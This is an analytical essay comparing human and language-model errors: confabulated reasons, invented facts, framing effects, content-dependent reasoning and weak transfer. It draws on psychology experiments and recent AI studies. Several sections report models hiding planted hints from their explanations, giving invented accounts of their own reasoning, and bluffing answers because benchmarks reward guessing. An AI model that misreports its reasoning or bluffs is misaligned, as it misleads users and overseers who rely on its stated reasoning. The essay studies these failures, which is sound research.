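Confabulation can mean inventing a fact about the world, such as a book that does not exist, or inventing a reason for something one did. Psychologists have repeatedly found in experiments that ordinary people invent reasons without realizing it. These experiments are much weaker evidence about invented facts, since a person who doesn't know something can often say so. The human-error reply is therefore stronger for invented reasons than for invented facts.

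### How people explain their choices

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it mattered.

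In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the share of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

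A third experiment suggests where such reasons come from. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same thing. The readers seem to have relied on a general theory of what moves people, which anyone could apply without reading the description.

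Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misstate their reasons in daily life. Even so, most participants who watched a badly focused film correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that skeptics who cite the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can accurately report that one pair seemed better made without knowing that its position made it seem so.

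### Reasons for choices that people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26 percent when later reports were included. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so their explanations sometimes retained a trace of the real preference.

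The effect extends beyond faces. When Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched samples of jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses, then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants detected only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. The rate may be especially low because the text was unfamiliar and participants could not see the two responses side by side when they gave their reasons.

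Surgery for epilepsy sometimes cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test of one such patient, in which the half that controls speech saw a bird's foot and the other half saw a snowstorm. The patient's right hand picked a picture of a chicken and the left hand picked a shovel. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga does not say how often patients invent such reasons, and their brains are unusual. But the case shows that someone can explain an action fluently without access to its cause.

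Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 language models. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time. The models did much better than the people, but they had an easier task, because their original answers were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, but only four of the 15 models got significantly worse, and six remained nearly perfect.

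An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to the card trick. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it didn't belong, and Claude called the word an accident. He then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity at a point before the word appeared. This time Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

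### Whether a model's stated reasons drove its answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. This resembles the *Rabbit, Run* result, in which readers also gave a standard explanation instead of the real cause.

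Researchers have also tested models as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of these studies. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong and justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

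In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models available in December 2025 on exam questions with planted hints at wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them.

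The evidence doesn't go that far. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, and an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that didn't affect the answer. The follow-up question also prompted the models to look for a hint in text they could still read. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, they reported one 68.2 percent of the time. The remaining finding is close to the word-pair result. The students could recall the pairs and the models could find the hints, but they seldom mentioned them when explaining their answers.

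Models also justify choices made at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used random sampling to settle a model's choice and then placed the result in the conversation. The model's later explanations supported whichever choice had come up. When the paper supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models gave that reason, so they could report a reason when there was one.

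None of this is good evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. People can reason even though they often misstate what drove a choice, and Claude got the sum right while describing the wrong method. The results matter much more to people who oversee a model by reading its stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7 percent depend on the written steps accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

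### Whether models can observe their own internal states

A false explanation doesn't rule out some self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge in models, Lindsey added a known pattern to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. For example, when he added the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It detected the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best settings, and Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm."

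Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest a simpler explanation. A model might detect only that something is odd, without representing that someone has altered its internal state. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model toward a concept. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers could not run Lindsey's experiment on the Claude models he used, so their result weakens his interpretation but does not refute it.

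The low success rate may also be weak evidence about what the networks can learn. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent, with no false alarms. The trained models also named 71.2 percent of concepts that had not appeared in that training. Singh and colleagues would probably answer that training can give a model a special-purpose detector, but a 20 percent success rate before such training would still not be an upper limit.

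Models can also be asked what would have changed their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked to alter an input so that their answer would change tended to make needlessly large changes. When they tried to make small ones, the answer often stayed the same. Telling the models to predict their own behavior did not help significantly, and the researchers suggested that the limitation might be fundamental. Later results make that less likely. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain their own behavior gave explanations that tracked later changes in it, even though the explanations used to train them stayed the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings on certain tasks, but not universally or reliably.

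Researchers at Anthropic have tried to avoid relying on self-report by training one copy of a model to translate internal states into English and another to reconstruct those states from the English. They judge a translation by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can pick out the right state without correctly describing what it does, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. These translations therefore need independent checks too.

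### Hinton, Marcus and the pet chicken

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that confabulations are "exactly what people do, we do it all the time." His example was Gary Marcus, who had called GPT-3 a master of pastiche. Hinton replied that neural networks store numerical weights and no text, so Marcus was making up how they work. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus answers that he meant pastiche as an analogy, and that networks can reproduce long passages of their training text. Even if Marcus had been wrong about neural networks, he would have been holding a mistaken theory rather than inventing a fact, so his case is a poor example of confabulation.

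Marcus has a better example. ChatGPT once stated, with no evidence, that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects it mixed him up with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus says he has never met a person who made up anything so outlandish, except as a joke.

Marcus is relying on personal experience, and he sets aside people with disorders such as schizophrenia. Healthy participants in the face experiment did invent reasons, but they were holding a photograph that the experimenter treated as the one they had chosen. Inventing a pet for a stranger without such prompting seems much less human, particularly when the speaker is free to say "I don't know." Marcus also repeats his point that model errors have a different cause from human ones, but a different cause would not make them permanent.

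In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models may confabulate less often than people but in more surprising ways. Marcus could accept that models confabulate in more surprising ways, and the Henrietta case is a good example. The claim about frequency is harder to judge because the usual measures of human error involve different tasks.

### Why rates of invented facts are hard to compare

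One possible human baseline is how often scientific papers misquote their sources. But scientists can consult a source while they write, and a citation may be wrong because they misread or exaggerated it. Few scientists would try to produce a reference from memory, as a model does when it can't look up the paper. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. For a fair comparison, scientists would have to write references without a library and be allowed to leave blanks, or the models would need access to the papers.

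False memories are a poor match for a different reason. Gazzaniga writes that people who have seen new information usually also claim to remember things that were not part of it. He describes one explanation, that people form a general picture of what happened and later fill in details that fit. For instance, someone might remember a beach umbrella that was not in a holiday photograph. That is a smaller error than inventing Henrietta, but a percentage that counts each as one false statement would not show the difference.

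To test Amodei's claim that models invent facts less often than people, researchers would have to give people and current models the same questions, access to sources and freedom to decline to answer. They would also have to count invented facts separately from ordinary mistakes. No one appears to have published such a comparison, so the claim remains a guess.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training makes some invented facts likely and that testing then keeps models from unlearning the habit. Their account of training begins with a simpler task than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, roughly:

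error rate when generating statements ≥ 2 × error rate when judging them

The judging test uses an equal mix of valid and false statements. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability. The full result subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and when the model's probabilities match its training text well.

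No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly trained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Developers can later train the model to avoid such errors by answering "I don't know." The argument doesn't depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time, so it differs from Marcus's view that the errors come from the way language models work. It also differs from the theorems that every model must hallucinate.

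Most benchmarks discourage "I don't know" as an answer because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in exams. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

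If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a blank scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent with a one-point penalty and 75 percent with a three-point penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so reinforcement learning from their ratings can also reward bluffing.

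This makes the human-error reply more specific than Hinton's version. People also invent answers when a test rewards it, and life outside school teaches them to be more careful. This also suggests a remedy, which is for developers to change how they score models. But that will work only if a model can distinguish reliable answers from guesses.

### Whether models have a signal of what they don't know

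One way to look for such a signal is to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them will be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Developers can correct for overconfidence if a model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

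Anthropic found more direct evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity representing a familiar name suppresses that circuit and Claude answers. Claude declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. But when the researchers switched on the activity for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. Changing this activity changed whether Claude confabulated, so the activity was at least part of the cause.

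The same circuit can fail without interference. When Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the familiarity can be enough to suppress the "I don't know." That would fit Henrietta, since Marcus is famous and his pets are not, although nobody has traced ChatGPT's answer this way. People make a related mistake. Research cited by Singh and colleagues shows that they sometimes judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it seems.

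A signal inside a network is of little use if it doesn't affect the answer. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers replaced a word in the output of 19 models and let them continue. On average, every model became less certain about what came next and assigned the text a lower probability. But the models pointed out that something was wrong in only 1 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, and almost never said that someone had substituted a word.

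These findings contradict the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models lack metacognition entirely, at least if metacognition includes any internal measure of uncertainty. Singh and colleagues are right that such a measure falls short of a model examining its own thoughts. But to avoid inventing a birthday, a model needs only a signal that is usually weaker when it hasn't learned the date, and training that makes it decline to answer when the signal is weak.

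### Whether models can check their own work

Marcus wrote in *Humans versus Machines* that language models "NEVER fact-check what they say," and in his reply to Hinton he called them "constitutionally unable" to do so. Taken literally, this is no longer true. Reasoning models double-check some of their work, and a model with a search tool can look up a dissertation. Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that use inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations, and this method would have flagged the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave.

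A narrower version of Marcus's claim, that models do not check themselves reliably, holds up better. The replies that ignored a substituted word support it, and telling a model to be careful can make its answers worse. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and say whether they would follow them, the models reported every hint in the main experiment. But they also followed the misleading hints more often, by 23.7 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

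People are unreliable checkers too, as the undetected swaps show, but someone who has never heard of Henrietta rarely needs to check whether she exists. The most useful evidence on whether models are catching up to people would be how often the newest ones decline questions they cannot answer, and how often they wrongly decline questions they can. Both rates are needed because a model that declined everything would never invent a fact.

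## Framing effects and reasoning that depends on content

Almost no comparable human error rates exist for invented facts, but for decades psychologists have measured how people's answers change with the wording or subject of a problem. Their results started a dispute about whether people are irrational, and arguments from both sides now recur in disputes about language models.

### The disease problem and the card task

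In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and otherwise all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain program.

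In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Rational choice, as usually defined, should not depend on how the options are described.

Peter Wason's 1966 selection task tests reasoning about rules. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are given the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side, and they must choose the cards that could prove it false. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule. Typically about 10 percent of people get this right, and many choose A and 4.

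Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, kept the logic but changed the rule to one requiring anyone drinking beer to be over 19. Seventy-three percent of participants solved this version, while none solved the version with letters and numbers. This is a content effect, meaning that accuracy changes with what a problem is about even though its logical form stays the same.

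A model's failure on the abstract card task is almost no evidence that it lacks an ability. If 90 percent of people also fail, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.1.

### Irrationality or performance error

The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. In his view, the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, so people must have the competence those standards describe. He attributed answers marked wrong to performance errors, a lack of training, or the experimenter's use of the wrong standard.

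Defenders of language models sometimes argue similarly, but Cohen's reason for crediting people with competence doesn't apply to models. He thought people were the source of the standards, and nobody thinks models are. His position also makes it hard to say what could count against human rationality.

In *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) tested some of these claims. They considered four explanations for a wrong answer: a passing lapse, limited mental capacity, a mistaken standard, and a different but sensible understanding of the question. People's scores on many reasoning tasks were correlated, which random lapses would not explain. People with higher scores on university entrance tests also gave the standard answer more often, including on the abstract card task, which suggests that limited capacity explains some of the errors. On a few problems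 they did not, so the standard may have been mistaken or people may have understood the question differently.

### Human-like errors in earlier models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested several models on the selection task and on short logical arguments. Like people, the models did better on the selection task when the rule was realistic, and they were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. An example of such an argument is "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers."

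The psychologist Leda Cosmides had attributed people's success with rules like the one about beer to an evolved ability to catch cheats. The models have no such evolutionary history, so learning from text can evidently produce a similar advantage, though that doesn't settle where people's advantage comes from.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, used questions for which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made these intuitive errors much as people do, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them.

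The intuitive errors had appeared as models grew larger, so anyone who extrapolated from GPT-3 would have expected them to stay. Size probably doesn't explain why they vanished in ChatGPT. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the two models were likely similar in size, and that GPT-3 could already do the mathematics needed to solve such problems. ChatGPT usually worked through the steps in writing, but it also got most of the questions right when the researchers prevented this. Its training probably included similar questions.

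By 2026 these questions were too easy and too famous to reveal much. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a decision model called Jev six of them, 500 times each, and Jev was right every time. Jev was also right every time on an adapted question about a cycling race, but it gave the correct answer a probability of 90.5 percent, compared with 96 to 100 percent on the originals.

### Biases that are larger than human ones, or different

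Some of the clearest differences between models and people appear in moral choices. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. Most models also leaned toward answering "no," which people did not. A model with that leaning can give opposite advice about the same dilemma depending on how someone words the question. Both biases reappeared when models were given everyday dilemmas from Reddit, but people showed neither bias there, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

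People don't share the lean toward "no", so a defender cannot excuse it by pointing to human error. But it is poor evidence of a limit of the method. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning had probably produced the biases. Developers could presumably change that training.

No one has measured a human counterpart to some of the sensitivities found in models. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)." They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people on moral questions therefore do not hold up.

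The effect of gain and loss wording depends on the type of model. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Conversational models, which are not trained to reason at length, reacted more strongly to the wording than people did, while reasoning models hardly reacted at all. In these problems one gamble had the higher expected payoff, so a model that calculated the payoffs would choose the same gamble under either wording. In the disease problem, calculating doesn't favor either program, because both save 200 people on average.

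Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave versions of the disease problem to models that answered directly. Loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and the other four models fell in between. Tversky and Kahneman's 50-point difference is within that range. A group of 198 students showed a 19-point difference when they read little or nothing beyond the problem. That figure is hard to compare with the others because the students always saw the gain problems first, and the gain and loss problems were about different topics.

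Before choosing, the models could sometimes read up to four cards with further details. The cards narrowed the gap in 17 of 18 comparisons, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points with four cards and 60 with none. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so the cards may simply have pushed models toward the safe option. Chandramouli and Gernand also point out that their two outbreak versions may not be exactly equivalent, since one gives only the number of people saved and the other gives the number who will die, 400. The same doubt applies to the original experiment.

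*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), the largest recent survey, gave 82 models a vote in which their own interest could conflict with the group's. The models chose one option 4.3 percent of the time under one wording and 68.8 percent under a logically equivalent one. This is a good reason to test several wordings before relying on a model, but the survey has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether people would have answered more consistently.

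### People and 46 models on everyday problems

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether people and models make such errors for the same reason. Skeptics often take a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that it matches patterns without a model of the world. Studdiford and Lupyan suspected that people mostly match patterns too.

Researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short fill-in-the-blank problems with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The choices were that the soup gets colder or warmer, and the intended answer was "colder." The 433 problems covered 11 categories, including changes to objects, positions and compass directions. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause.

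People got 71 percent right, where guessing would give 50. They did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was something nearby, such as a painting, although the same rule applies to both. Models had similar trouble. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, favored the right answer. Gemma was right only 61 percent of the time, so it did worse than people overall, but it tended to have trouble with the same kinds of problem.

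Another set of problems varied a single noun. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent answered this way when the coffee was replaced with stew. Gemma's answers also varied with the noun, but they correlated less strongly with people's answers, at 0.40 over 96 such problems.

To find out whether people had just been careless, the researchers tested a second group and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. An initial error multiplied the odds of an error the second time by 3.84, which would raise a 30 percent chance of error to about 62 percent. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. This is strong evidence against random lapses, but the procedure is unclear because the calculation also needs repeats of questions that people first got right, and the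 description mentions repeating only those they got wrong.

### Disabling parts of the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models, in their attention heads. These are small components, usually hundreds in each model, that carry information from one word to another. The experiment had five steps:

1. They wrote variants of each problem. Some changed a detail that determines the answer, such as "North" to "South." Others changed only the content, such as "painting" to "mountain."
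2. They ran the original problem but replaced the activity of one head with its activity from a variant, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved. For many of these measurements they used an approximation that closely matched the full procedure.
3. They ranked the heads. A content-sensitive head affected the answer mainly when the content changed, and an abstraction-sensitive head mainly when the relevant relation changed.
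4. They disabled heads by setting their output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive and gradually adding more, up to half of all the heads in the model. After each addition they recalculated the correlation with human accuracy.
5. They repeated this with abstraction-sensitive heads and with heads picked at random.

Disabling even a few content-sensitive heads made Gemma match people less closely. Its correlation with human accuracy was about 0.20 lower than when the researchers disabled abstraction-sensitive heads. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than disabling random ones. Across 15 models, the difference between disabling content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads was about 0.14. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

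### Whether people and models are both matching patterns

The stew problem is a weak example of a human error. A reader who takes the sentences as one story will assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, whereas a cup of coffee on a table is ready to drink. Other versions put steak, chicken or fish on the table, and food from a refrigerator would get warmer there even with the stove off. In another problem, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor. The intended answer is that the glass was on the floor, but 73 percent of people chose the table, which seems reasonable.

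The retest doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone who understands a question differently will probably understand it the same way both times. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, and asked only which answer was more likely. They could also reply that filling in the story from familiar situations is what they mean by pattern matching, but a person with an excellent model of kitchens would do the same, because people heat stew on stoves and mostly don't heat coffee there. Adding "Ali leaves the stew on the table" would help separate a mistake from a sensible guess.

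The errors on the compass problems are harder to explain away. If Milwaukee is east of Ali and Ali turns around, Milwaukee is still east, yet only a third of people chose that answer. The exact figure is uncertain because an average of only about 18 people answered each of the main problems, but people made the same kind of error with other directions and objects.

General damage to the models could also explain the results of the attention-head experiment. Disabling content-sensitive heads reduced the 15 models' accuracy as well as their match with people. These heads tend to sit early in the network, where much of the later processing depends on them, so disabling them may impair a model broadly, and a badly impaired model would no longer match people. Disabling random heads is an imperfect control for this. A better control would be to disable a set of other heads whose removal lowers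 accuracy by the same amount.

Studdiford and Lupyan's only evidence about people is the pattern of their participants' answers. They did not observe what happened in the participants' minds, and nobody disabled anything in a person, either. They also accept that people can represent abstract causes, and that someone who gets a compass problem wrong can reconsider it and see the mistake.

The strongest models matched people less closely. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 percent, mostly because they avoided errors that people made. This is evidence against the idea that models can't exceed human accuracy on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the problems that people found harder, so the same features may have made them difficult for both, although DeepSeek-R1 overcame the difficulty more often.

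### Three possible causes of a shared bias

A model may share a bias with people because it copied the bias from human text, because it processes information in a similar way, or because both have too little time or capacity and fall back on a shortcut. The answers can look identical in all three cases, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the model changes.

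| Cause | Larger model, same training | Different training | More thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human text | The bias stays or grows, because the model imitates text more closely | It shrinks if training rewards other answers | It changes little |
| Similar processing | It stays, even on unfamiliar problems | It shrinks on problems like those in training but returns on others | It shrinks if written steps replace the quick judgment |
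| Limited resources | It shrinks | It shrinks only if training teaches a more efficient method | It shrinks the most |

These predictions are rough, and a bias can have several causes, but copying looks like a good explanation for part of the models' response to the disease problem. With further details available, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in deaths, which closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test whether familiarity or the mention of deaths was responsible. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that Jev's probabilities shifted in the same direction as people's on the original framing problem but in the opposite direction on an edited one. This is hard to explain if Jev has a general human-like attitude to losses.

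Limited resources do not explain the effect of model size well. Intuitive errors like GPT-3's had appeared as models grew, which would be surprising if a lack of capacity caused them. However, a very small model may understand too little of the question to make the same mistake as humans.

Retraining has mixed effects on bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on each other's instruction data. Their patterns of bias depended more on pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, than on the instruction data. Both copying and similar processing could produce this result. *CogBias* (2026) notes that later training can also strengthen a bias, based on its review of studies in which instruction-tuned models were sometimes more sensitive to framing. Later training can weaken a bias too. When Ge and colleagues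 compared related open models, those trained in mathematical reasoning came much closer to choosing the higher expected payoff.

The effect of more thinking time is hard to separate from the effect of that training. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o recommended pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley in 41.5 percent of 1,000 tries, and the reasoning model o1-mini in 99.2 percent. On this dilemma o1-mini showed no sign of the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found, but the two models differed in training as well as thinking time. Ge and colleagues also found that most of the conversational models they tested came closer to the higher payoff when they explained their choices in one sentence than when they wrote out the mathematics, so writing more is evidently not enough without the right training.

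A cleaner test would use problems that appear in no training text, several sizes of model with the same training, and a fixed range of thinking time for each model. People would answer the same problems both in a hurry and at leisure. The test would also need to score decision quality, because a model can avoid the familiar biases and still decide badly, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

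Of the three causes, similar processing would be the closest to a limit of the method, because any network that learns from examples might have it. But people would then have the same limit, and they often get around it with diagrams, formal procedures, and pen and paper. A skeptic would have to explain why a model could not get around it by reasoning in writing.

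## Generalization beyond familiar cases

Decades of psychological tests show that people are worse at applying what they know to new situations than AI skeptics often suggest. These skeptics contrast people with models, which they say can handle only problems like those in their training.

### How well people transfer what they know

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Of 50 students who saw only this problem, 8 percent thought of this solution.

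Another group first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but not a small one, so he sends small units down many roads and they all arrive at once. The students could reread the story while they worked, and the instructions said it might give them a hint. In this group, 76 percent proposed rays from different directions, though some left out a detail such as the rays' low intensity.

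Most people don't apply a story's solution to a similar problem without a hint to use the story. Pedone (2001) reports that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10 percent of people solved the tumor problem with no story, and about 30 percent did after a story like the general's. About another 50 percent solved it after a hint to use the story. In one experiment, only nine of the 22 students who worked out the general's plan for themselves went on to solve the tumor problem, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the first problem.

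A brief hint was enough to get most of these students to reason by analogy, so their difficulty was in noticing that the story was relevant. A model that fails to use something it knows may also need only a reminder, as some did on the car wash question. But this explanation doesn't apply to the many tests of models that state the relevant rule in the prompt.

People also depend on familiar appearances. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which players must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players nothing about the goal. The 120 people who played the original version averaged 1.8 minutes and 3.3 deaths.

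Other groups played versions with the same layout, rules and shortest route but different pictures. When plain colored blocks replaced the objects, the averages rose to 4.3 minutes and 11.1 deaths. When the researchers hid all the visual cues at once, including which surfaces the figure could stand on, the averages rose to 20 minutes and 40 deaths. Players in this version moved almost at random, and so many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

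Familiar knowledge can even make people perform worse. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much. A sharp drop on unfamiliar material does not by itself prove that a learner lacks general ability, because people show such drops too.

### Changes that hurt models more than people

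Skeptics have a better argument, which compares how much scores drop for people and for models when a problem is altered. Researchers change a detail that should not matter and give both versions of the problem to people and models. If people do equally well on the two versions, the change did not make the problem inherently harder, so a drop in the models' scores needs another explanation. The obvious one is that the models relied on having seen similar problems.

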